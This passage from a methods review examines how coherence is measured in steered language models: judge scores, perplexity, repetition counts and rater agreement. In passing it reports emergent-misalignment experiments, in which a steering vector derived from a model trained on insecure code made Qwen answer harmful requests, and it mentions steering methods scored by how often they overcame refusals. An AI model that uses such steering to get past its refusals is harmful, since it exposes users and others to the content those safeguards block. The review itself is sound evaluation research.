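Studies can also set a minimum coherence score for each answer. Cao and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, where a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example becomes harmful in unrelated areas. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code, subtracted the original model's average activations from the copy's, and used the difference to steer the original. They then gave the steered model 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. An answer counted as misaligned only if one judge's scores marked it as harmful and its coherence score was above 50.

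The table shows three of the five strengths they tested. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the counts.

| Strength | Mean coherence | Answers above 50 | Harmful answers among these | Share of all 313 answers | Share of answers above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 26.43 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At strength 3, the misalignment rate is 12.8% when measured as the share of all answers that are both coherent and harmful. Excluding the 250 incoherent answers from the total raises the rate to 63.5%.

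The choice of denominator could reverse a trend. At strength 2.5, 117 of the 313 answers (37.4%) were both harmful and coherent. As a share of all answers, such answers fell sharply between strengths 2.5 and 3. But if at least 185 answers met the minimum coherence score at 2.5, the share of coherent answers that were harmful was higher at 3 than at 2.5.

Discarding incoherent answers can also make steering appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. Suppose an unsteered model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 10. Steering then turns 60 of the refusals into gibberish and changes nothing else. After the researchers discard the gibberish, 10 of the remaining 40 answers are harmful, so the measured rate of harmful answers rises from 10% to 25% even though the model complied with no additional requests. Comparing these 40 answers with the unsteered model's answers to the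 same requests would reveal the error, because 10 of those were harmful too.

Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all 313 answers in the total, but a low rate can still be mistaken for safe behaviour. They point out that the fall to 0% at strength 5 was not a return to safe behaviour, since only four answers passed the minimum. One output at this strength began with stray formatting codes and got a coherence score of almost 0.

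It would be clearer to report three counts for each strength:

| Strength | Coherent and harmful | Coherent, not counted as harmful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 309 |

The minimum is also somewhat arbitrary. Under the rubric, a score of 50 means an answer is confused or rambling, but an answer that scores 51 passes even though it can hardly be much better. One point might decide whether a harmful answer that drifts off topic halfway through is counted. Reporting the rate with minimums of, say, 40, 50 and 70 would show whether the conclusion depends on the minimum chosen.

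### Degenerate text counted as success

Without a check on coherence, damaged text can make a steering method look better than it is. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, used a classifier to measure how often steering overcame a model's refusals. Two variants of their method, HiDRA, had the highest success rates but often produced degenerate text. The researchers discovered this only by reading the outputs, which tended to repeat words or phrases near the end. They marked both results as unreliable and used a different variant by default.

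The classifier may have been right about some of these answers. The repetition often came near the end, so a model may have complied with the request before its text broke down. But the classifier checked only for harmful content, not whether the whole answer was usable, so anyone who chose a variant by success rate alone would have picked a broken one.

Other evaluations may contain similar errors that nobody has looked for. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* cites a 2025 study by Siu and colleagues that covered 17 safety datasets but never assessed whether the steered text was coherent.

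### The case for a single score

A single score is far better than no check, and its main advantage is the time it saves. Sprejer and colleagues collected 9,576 answers from each of two models. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 319 hours, or eight full working weeks, to rate them all. A model judge makes it practical to test many behaviours and steering strengths, which matters because the damage to coherence varies so much between them.

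A single score also detects gross collapse. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, mean coherence fell from 94 to 4 between the weakest and the strongest steering, and any reasonable rubric would show such a change. The score was just as useful in a control experiment with a steering vector made from a model trained on secure code. This vector produced no harmful answers to the 313 requests, and all 313 answers passed the coherence minimum, so the absence of harmful answers was not due to collapse.

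Using the same score also lets researchers compare methods across papers. *AxBench* originally found that steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the autoencoder features with a supervised method and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. They could make this comparison because AxBench fixes the scoring procedure. Such comparisons require the same rubric and judge, and even then a method can lose relevance and gain fluency without a clear change in its combined score.

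The scores are probably more reliable for ranking settings than as absolute values. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* checked the ranking by also showing the judge two answers to the same prompt and asking which was better. These comparisons put the steering strengths in the same order as the scores did. But the same model judged both times, so the check can't detect a preference that affects both methods. It also doesn't measure how well such judges agree with people.

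Some evidence suggests that a judge's coherence score reflects more than style. Sprejer and colleagues found that it correlated at about 0.30 with whether the model chose the right answer. Answers with coherence scores near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options, while those with a score of 5 were right 70–90% of the time. Part of this correlation arises because they counted responses without a properly marked final choice as wrong, and such responses were often incoherent. A correlation of 0.30 means that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in correctness, so the score of any one answer is a poor guide to whether it is right.

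## Perplexity, repetition counts and other automatic measures

Model judges are expensive to run, so many steering studies also report statistics that a simple program can compute from the text. The most common is perplexity, which can improve when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Counts of repeated words detect this repetition much better, but none of these statistics can detect an answer that drifts to an unrelated topic, such as from closets to soup, in well-formed sentences.

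### Perplexity and the problem of loops

A scoring model reads the text and gives each token tᵢ a probability p(tᵢ), based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Perplexity equals 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 5 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Researchers usually treat lower values as a sign of more fluent text.

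If a model is stuck in a loop and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Varied prose whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.2 has a perplexity of 1/0.2, or 5, so the loop gets the better score. An answer that is varied prose in the first half and a loop in the second has a perplexity of 2.36, which is also better than the score for varied prose throughout.

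Loops score well on perplexity because language models assign a high probability to further repetition. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), each copy of a sentence makes another copy more probable, and the effect is stronger for sentences that were already probable. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports a large increase in probability after ten copies in every model tested.

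Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from Wikipedia and damaged them by repeating the last ten tokens of each one 12 times. Average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 4.84. A few very high values inflated the first average, but perplexity did not rise for any of the damaged passages. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway, which may explain part of the drop.

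They also found that perplexity depends on things that hardly affect quality. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 on their own and 60.6 when joined. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. Perplexity may therefore rise if steering shortens answers or removes their final full stop, even if the writing is just as good.

Nonsense can get a low perplexity without looping exactly. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) strung together random picks from the ten most common four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles. The result had a perplexity of 4.5 under GPT-2, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs.

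Very low perplexity is a warning sign, so the perplexity of ordinary text is a better target than the lowest possible value. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) argued for this early on, using human text with a perplexity of 12.38 as the target.

Even this can fail with steered text. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) tested whether steering could leave a hidden watermark in a model's writing. One experiment steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language, with steering strength expressed as a fraction of the activation's length.

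| Steering strength | Perplexity relative to unsteered text |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | too damaged to score |

At a strength of 0.6, one answer in ten had collapsed into a loop such as "The singular and singularly singular singular". Yet the perplexity was closer to the unsteered baseline than at 0.4, where the text was mostly just more generic. The average at 0.6 probably combines loops, which lower it, with other text that had become harder to predict, which raises it. Perplexity can therefore stay near the baseline because two kinds of damage cancel out.

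Perplexity detects some damage. A random vector at a strength of 0.4 raised the same model's perplexity more than 5,000-fold. Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity and repetition rose together as they steered more tokens. They used a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already written, and two limits on the steered activations. Both measures were higher without these safeguards, so the extra repetition did not hide the damage in that case.

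A moderate rise in perplexity is hard to interpret. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and describes this as minimal degradation. That may be right, but the same rise could come from slightly odd wording in every answer or from a few garbled answers partly offset by a few repetitive ones. The study also reports rates of repetition and gibberish, which help distinguish between these possibilities.

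### Which model should compute perplexity

The steered model should not score its own text while the steering is on. If a vector raises the probability of the word "soup" everywhere, the model will also give "soup" a high probability when it scores the answer. The score would measure the model's confidence in its own word choices, which can be very high even when the model is badly steered.

Switching the steering off solves this problem but leaves another, because models tend to give better scores to text from related models. He et al. trained GPT-2 models of three sizes to write Wikipedia-style text, then scored that text with the original models and with OPT-2.7B, which comes from a different developer. Lower scores are better.

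| Writer of the text | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

Each GPT-2 model gave the best score to text from the model of its own size. The outside scorer ranked the largest model first, as most researchers would expect. In a steering study, a model's bias toward its own text would favour the unsteered baseline and make steering look more damaging than it is.

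For these reasons, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen and SmolLM models but computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B. However, an outside model still gives loops low perplexity. When Pletenev scored the formal text again with Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio at a strength of 0.6 was 1.13 instead of 1.15. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also used Llama-3.1-8B as an outside scorer and found that perplexity did not match judged coherence, probably because of repetitive text.

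### A proof that low perplexity can hide an error

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a model can assign very low perplexity to a correct answer that it would never give. They considered a simple task in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the model can copy one string, such as a row of zeros, correctly and confidently at any length.
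2. By an earlier theorem, changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly changes the model's probabilities.
3. If one of the zeros becomes a 1, the model therefore still writes only zeros, and its copy is wrong.
4. The perplexity of the correct copy is an average over all the symbols, so the effect of the one wrong prediction shrinks as the string gets longer.

For example, suppose the model gives the changed symbol a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.999. The perplexity of the correct copy is 2.00 for a string of 10 symbols, 1.07 for 100 and 1.01 for 1,000. The model looks almost perfect on the longest string by this measure, although it gets every string wrong.

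The proof covers Transformers, the design behind most language models, if their method of encoding word positions meets a mathematical condition that most current methods satisfy. It also assumes the model always picks the most probable symbol. Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B and saw the same trend, with some noise.

This result has limited bearing on fluency, because it concerns whether a model predicts the right symbols, not whether a text reads well, and it involves no steering. But the fourth step applies to any text, because averaging hides isolated faults. Suppose every token in an answer has a probability of 0.2, except for one absurd word with a probability of 0.0001. The absurd word raises the perplexity from 5 to 5.53 in an answer of 75 tokens, but only to 5.05 in one of 750. A plot of each token's surprisal would show the word clearly in both answers.

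### Type-token ratio

The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One of the steering methods that Macocco and colleagues tested made SmolLM3-3B repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 6/10. The ratio is 6/20 for two copies and 6/(10n) for n copies. Unlike perplexity, the ratio gets worse as the loop continues.

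The ratio also tends to fall as good text gets longer, because a writer can't avoid reusing words such as "the" and "of". Researchers who study children's speech have known this for decades. Yang, Rosvold and Bernstein Ratner (2022), in *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children’s Spoken Language*, found that the ratio made typically developing children look worse than children with language delays, and that it tended to be lower for children who spoke in longer utterances. Similarly, a steered model's answer that stops after one sentence could score higher than a good long answer.

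*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that scores of this kind are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and suggests cutting every text to the length of the shortest. Here is the result for the four closet answers, with the last sentence of answer B repeated until the text is long enough:

| Answer | First 33 words | First 58 words |
|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 25/33 = 0.76 | 45/58 = 0.78 |
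| B, loops | 21/33 = 0.64 | 21/58 = 0.36 |
| C, mixes closet and kitchen tips | 32/33 = 0.97 | too short |
| D, drifts to soup | 30/33 = 0.91 | 52/58 = 0.90 |

Cutting the texts to 33 words leaves only two copies of the loop in answer B, so B looks only slightly worse than A. Loops often start late, so a short cut-off can remove them altogether. A more basic problem is that the two answers in the table that wander off topic get the highest scores, because each new topic brings new words.

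Another solution is to compute the ratio in a moving window and average the results. The window must be longer than the repeated passage. With a window of ten words, the carrot sentence scores 0.6 however many times the model repeats it, because every window contains the same six words. With a window of 20 words, a long run of repetitions scores 0.3.

### Repeated sequences

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words. The repeated n-gram rate is the share of these sequences that are copies of earlier ones:

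repeated n-gram rate = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

*Copy Is All You Need* (2023) gives this formula as a percentage. One copy of the carrot sentence contains eight three-word sequences, six of them different, so the rate is 25%. Two copies contain 18, eight of them different, so the rate is 56%. Good text often repeats single words but seldom repeats longer sequences, so this measure distinguishes loops from ordinary prose better than the type-token ratio does. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), the rate was 43% for a model that always picked the most probable token and 0.5% for human-written text.

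Pletenev used four-word sequences to catch the loops that perplexity missed. An answer counted as collapsed if it was empty or if fewer than half of its four-word sequences were distinct. A steering setting failed if more than 5% of its answers had collapsed. Two copies of the carrot sentence would barely avoid counting as collapsed, with nine distinct sequences out of 17, and three copies would count as collapsed. As with a judge's scores, the share of collapsed answers is more informative than an average.

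In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to talk about the Eiffel Tower and compared several measures that need little compute with a model judge's scores. The rate of repeated three-word sequences correlated at −0.9 with judged fluency. Surprisal under the unsteered model was only partly linked to fluency. It also rose when the steering worked, as it did with the film reviews that turned negative. A mild repetition penalty and less random word choice reduced repetition and improved judged fluency.

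Some researchers combine the two kinds of measure. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. Varied prose with a perplexity of 5 and 95% distinct pairs would score 0.95²/1.61, or 0.56. If the same prose falls into a loop after the first 30% of the text, perplexity drops to 1.74, the share of distinct pairs to about 30%, and the score to 0.16. The looping text correctly scores lower, but a low score doesn't show whether the text was repetitive or garbled.

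### Similarity between answers and changes in grammar

A model can also repeat itself across answers. Macocco and colleagues measured this with *generation similarity*, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of texts that a method produced for a concept. High values may mean that every prompt leads to the same loop, but they can also mean that the steering worked and the texts share a topic. A sensible passage about carrots and the loop "Carrots are carrot" had a similarity of 0.47, compared with about 0 for the loop and a sentence about London.

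The same team measured changes in grammar by counting parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. If P(k) is the share of words in unsteered text that belong to part of speech k, and Q(k) is the share in steered text, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

D = Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k))

The divergence between the part-of-speech shares of steered and unsteered text is 0 when the shares are identical. Suppose a quarter of the words in unsteered text are nouns. In the steered text "Carrots are carrot", two of the three words are nouns, and counting only nouns and non-nouns gives a divergence of 0.36. A high value doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because steering a model towards poetry or terse notes should change its grammar. The measure also doesn't depend on word order, so it would be 0 for the unsteered text with its words shuffled.

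### How well the measures match judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of these measures on steered text. They used four models (Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B), each in two versions. A *base* model has only learned to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned* one has had further training to follow requests. They tried to make each model write about 60 concepts, from carrots and kidneys to golf, using five methods:

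- CAA, the method by Panickssery and colleagues, adds a difference-of-means vector.
- ITI adds a vector taken from a classifier that separates activations with and without the concept.
- Linear AcT rescales and shifts activations so that their overall distribution resembles the one for text about the concept.
- Prompting tells the model that it specialises in the concept.
- Fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept.

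For each concept, method and model, the study generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from general prompts such as "Describe a place". A model judge, OLMo2-32B, scored each text from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the prompt. Its fluency scores agreed reasonably well with those of human raters.

On base models, the steering methods that brought out the concept made the text much less fluent. Of the three steering methods, CAA had the best balance between concept and fluency. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more of the concept and better text. But when the goal was to remove toxic language, all three steering methods did better than prompting or fine-tuning.

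Steering barely raised the concept scores of the instruction-tuned models above those of unsteered models, so their near-maximum fluency isn't evidence that steering is harmless. Steering can have a larger effect on instruction-tuned models. Louapre's steered Llama model had an average concept score of 1.03 out of 2 after a search for the best strength, but its fluency was 0.78, compared with 1.55 for a prompted model.

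The team then compared the cheap measures with the judge's scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

| Automatic measure | Judge's score | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Similarity of text to prompt | Following the prompt | 0.83 |
| Similarity of text to the concept's name | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| Share of texts a classifier rates harmless | Absence of toxic language | 0.96 |

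Five of their examples show how perplexity came to have no correlation with fluency:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The looping text has the lowest perplexity, and a short, grammatical question has the highest. Fine-tuned models in particular wrote ornate sentences that were fluent but hard to predict.

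Perplexity can still carry information about fluency when the rank correlation is 0. Spearman's ρ measures how steadily one variable rises or falls with another, so it can miss a relationship in which very low and very high values are both bad. The comparison also mixed models and methods whose normal perplexity differs, so perplexity might still follow fluency quite well for one model and one vector as the steering gets stronger.

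### Limits of the comparison

The correlations come from 48 averages, one for each combination of a model and a method (including no intervention), not from individual texts. If the methods differ mainly in how often they cause loops, those that cause more loops would have both a lower average type-token ratio and lower average fluency. This would produce a strong correlation even if the ratio were unrelated to fluency among texts without loops. The correlation of 0.81 therefore supports using the ratio to compare methods, but not to decide whether a particular answer is fluent.

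Half of the averages also come from instruction-tuned models, nearly all of which were very fluent, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two kinds of model rather than damage from steering.

The judge had instructions to ignore coherence with any broader context, and they included repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0 for fluency. Most of the damage was repetition, so a measure of repetition was likely to do well. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for better steering methods that cause subtler damage. They also suggest that developers might improve steering by maximising the ratio, but maximising it alone would be risky because a list of random words with no repeats scores a perfect 1.

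The texts were also short, with a limit of 100 tokens. The team checked continuations of 300 tokens and found negligible relative changes in the measures, which suggests that the results don't depend on that limit. But these measures would not have shown whether the longer texts followed a plan.

### Drift that these measures miss

Answer D would score well on almost every measure in this section. It has a higher type-token ratio than answer A, and it repeats no three-word sequence, whereas answer A repeats "those you wear". Its mix of nouns and verbs should be close to that of an ordinary answer, because recipes and household advice are both instructions. Its perplexity is probably unremarkable, since "soup" is easy to predict after "Cold weather is also when people want".

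Generation similarity might rise if many answers ended with soup. But it would also rise if every answer gave sound advice with kitchen comparisons, as answer A does, so it can't separate drift from successful steering. Similarity to the prompt is more promising if researchers plot it sentence by sentence, but a reply can score well without fulfilling the request. When Macocco and colleagues asked a model to tell a secret, it replied "I don't have secrets to share", which closely resembles the request.

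Contradictions are just as hard to detect. If answer A advised hanging the everyday clothes at eye level and later advised putting them on the top shelf, the type-token ratio and the repetition rate would hardly change. An entity grid would even count the second mention of the clothes as a sign of continuity.

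## How reliable human raters and model judges are

Coherence ratings are reliable if repeated ratings of the same text agree, and valid if they measure coherence. If a judge gives answer D, the closet advice that turns into a soup recipe, 95 out of 100 every time, the ratings are reliable but not valid, because the judge has missed the change of topic. Most research on both properties uses ordinary text, though one check by Macocco and colleagues included steered text.

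### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same rating. But raters who call almost everything coherent will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

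Suppose two people label 100 steered answers:

| | Rater 2: coherent | Rater 2: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: coherent | 45 | 10 |
| Rater 1: incoherent | 5 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 85 of 100 answers, so pₒ = 0.85. Rater 1 calls 55% of the answers coherent and rater 2 calls 50% coherent, so pₑ = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

If the raters had instead agreed on 80 coherent answers and 5 incoherent ones, with the same 15 disagreements, κ would be only 0.32, because chance agreement would rise to 0.78. Steered text is often this uneven, since nearly every answer is coherent at a low steering strength and almost none is at a high one, so κ can be low even if the raters are just as careful. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement.

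Raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with people on which of two chatbot answers was better. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes.

On a scale with several levels, ordinary kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* counts smaller disagreements less. A two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The two versions usually give different values for the same ratings, so a linear kappa from one study isn't comparable with a quadratic kappa from another.

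*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher. Suppose one judge gives three texts 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 40, 50 and 60. Their scores have a perfect correlation. But the average squared difference between the judges is 400, which is also the average squared difference between any two of the six scores, so α = 0.

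By convention, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good (*MÖVE*, 2026). Researchers can also compute alpha for one judge's repeated ratings of the same texts, as in *Rating Roulette* (2025).

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. It can describe a single rater or the average of several, and the second figure is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had three people rate each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. For coherence, the ICC was 0.492 for one rater and 0.744 for the average of three. The usual formula for the average of k raters gives the same result:

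3 × 0.492 / (1 + 2 × 0.492) = 0.744

### Holistic and incremental ratings of the same stories

Maimon and Tsarfaty tested whether people agree more about a text's coherence when they rate it sentence by sentence than when they rate it as a whole. Three versions of GPT-3 wrote 500 stories from titles, the stories averaging 6.5 sentences. Seven crowdworkers with experience of similar tasks trained in both methods, and at least two rated each story.

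For the holistic score, a rater read the whole story and gave it a number from 0 to 100. The instructions described a coherent text as well organised, with relevant details and an understandable message.

For the incremental rating, the rater saw one sentence at a time and decided whether it made sense on its own and after the earlier sentences. If it didn't, they chose one or more reasons from a list based on Reinhart's conditions. They could not look ahead or change an earlier answer. After the last sentence, they gave the whole story a final score.

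| Method | ICC | Quadratic κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.66 |
| Incremental | 0.968 | 0.827 | 0.86 |

Agreement on the final score was higher with the incremental method than with the holistic one on all three measures. The holistic alpha was just below the conventional minimum, while the incremental alpha was well above the threshold for good reliability.

Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that people agree more when they consider each sentence carefully. Part of the increase in agreement may come instead from raters basing their scores on how many faults they have just marked. The number of faults had a correlation of −0.89 with the final score. Two raters who marked the same faults would then give similar scores even if their overall impressions differed. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the incremental score is more valid, because the study had no independent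 measure of coherence to compare it with.

Coherent stories received similar scores under holistic and incremental rating, but incoherent ones tended to score higher under incremental rating. Maimon and Tsarfaty think this is because raters who examine each sentence try harder to make sense of it. A steering study could therefore find less damage with incremental ratings than with holistic ones, even if both methods were reliable.

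Raters agreed well about where a story first went wrong (κ = 0.84), but they generally agreed less about why. Kappa was 0.87 for whether a sentence broke cohesion, 0.81 for consistency and 0.69 for relevance. It was only 0.53 for each of the two relevance faults, irrelevance to the title and irrelevance to the earlier story.

One of the stories describes a long, dusty road, and its fifth sentence begins "He also felt angry all the time with his friend". All three raters marked it as incoherent, because "he" had not been mentioned before and the sentence had nothing to do with the earlier ones. Only one rater also called it irrelevant to the title, and another thought it contradicted the story so far. Their final scores were 2, 2 and 3.

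### Whether an overall score underweights drift

Maimon and Tsarfaty also compared the number of faults of each kind with the final score:

| Kind of fault | Correlation with the final score |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.81 |
| Consistency | −0.63 |
| Relevance | −0.44 |

They conclude that raters give more weight to a text's form than to its content. If raters do the same with steered text, their overall scores may give too little weight to drift. A rater who mainly reacts to missing links would find little wrong with answer D.

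The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because irrelevant sentences were less common than cohesion faults. A rare fault can't explain much of the variation in scores between stories, even if each one lowers the score a lot. Suppose an irrelevant sentence lowers the score by two points and a cohesion fault lowers it by one. If 5% of stories contain one irrelevant sentence, and stories are equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cohesion faults, the score's correlation is −0.36 with the number of irrelevant sentences and −0.93 with the number of cohesion faults.

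Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Maimon and Tsarfaty report that a single irrelevant sentence affected the final score more than a single non-cohesive one. Raters also disagreed more about relevance, which would weaken its correlation with the score.

The stories also contained little drift of the kind in answer D, which never returns to the closet. GPT-3 usually kept some connection to its story after an irrelevant sentence. We therefore do not know how heavily raters would penalise a text that leaves its topic for good. Until someone tests this, asking about relevance separately is safer than relying on an overall score.

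The experiment also had only seven raters, the stories were short and in English, and the models are now several years old. Most of the stories were fairly coherent, and none came from a steered model. The raters saw only text with corrected grammar, and they might agree less if they first had to decide whether garbled wording counts as incoherence.

Maimon and Tsarfaty gave some of the same tasks to GPT-3.5 without training it for them. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-3.5 scored 24% at choosing a story's overall level of coherence from five options and 72% at deciding whether a single sentence was coherent, though the second task was easier to guess because it had only two possible answers. It scored 59% at deciding whether a sentence was relevant, so relevance was not easy to judge even one sentence at a time.

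### A check on steered text

Macocco and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, OLMo2-32B, with their own ratings of 1,200 texts from their experiments on adding a concept. The sample included text from steered, prompted, fine-tuned and unmodified models. They divided the texts among themselves and rated each from 0 to 2, using the same instructions as the judge and without knowing which method had produced the text. The table covers the 1,188 texts in their published counts.

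| Rating | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Following the prompt | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |

The judge and the people gave the same score slightly more often for fluency than for the concept, yet kappa was lower for fluency. This is another effect of chance agreement. The average difference between judge and person was 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for the concept. The kappas imply that random pairing would have produced average differences of about 0.44 for fluency and 0.96 for the concept. Fluency scores were probably more tightly bunched, which made them easier to match by luck.

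The kappa for following the prompt was low because of 176 cases in which the judge gave a 2 and the person gave a 1. Most of these texts elaborated on the instruction instead of carrying it out. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted as an answer but the human raters did not. Counting those 176 cases as agreements would raise the share of identical scores from 69% to 84%, about the same as for the other two ratings.

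Under the published instructions, the judge should give a 1 to text that only comments on the instruction or specifies it further, so it seems to have had the right rule but not applied it. The judge also gave its top score for following the prompt to 72% of the texts in the study, so a high average on this scale is weak evidence that steered answers stayed on task.

The human raters agreed with one another more than the judge agreed with them. On 30 further texts that they all scored, their average linear kappa was 0.82. This is only a rough benchmark, because it averages over pairs of raters and all the measures, so agreement on fluency alone could be higher or lower. The raters also ran the study, and outsiders might agree less about what the scale means.

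The check supports using such a judge to compare the average fluency of different methods. It doesn't show that the judge can detect a loss of coherence, which it was instructed to ignore when rating fluency. The results also combine steered text with much cleaner text, so they don't show how well people and the judge agree about damaged answers.

### Severity, version changes and halo

A model judge can rank texts much as people do and still give scores that are far too low. Researchers who study exam marking call this low scoring *severity*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in a study that fixed its hypotheses and analyses before data collection. Twelve model judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

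On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

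Severity also changed between versions of the same model. The average score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. If researchers scored unsteered answers with one version and steered answers with the next, the change in severity could look like an effect of steering.

Using one version of the judge for both sets of answers removes a constant bias from the comparison. If the judge marks everything 15 points too low, the difference between steered and unsteered answers stays the same. But the bias still matters when answers must reach a minimum score. An answer that deserves 60 would get 45 and fall below a minimum of 50, so a harsh judge would discard more of the steered text. In the essay study, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's.

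A judge's bias can vary with the quality of the text. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was relatively generous to weak essays and harsh to strong ones. A judge like this would underestimate the damage from steering, because it would raise the scores of damaged answers and lower those of good ones. The pattern didn't appear in the third set and was reversed in the fourth, so researchers would have to test for it on their own texts.

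In another rater effect, called *halo*, an overall impression influences scores that should be separate. A judge put off by garbled wording might also give a lower relevance score to an answer that stayed on topic. Fluency and relevance would then seem to fall together, even if steering had affected only one of them.

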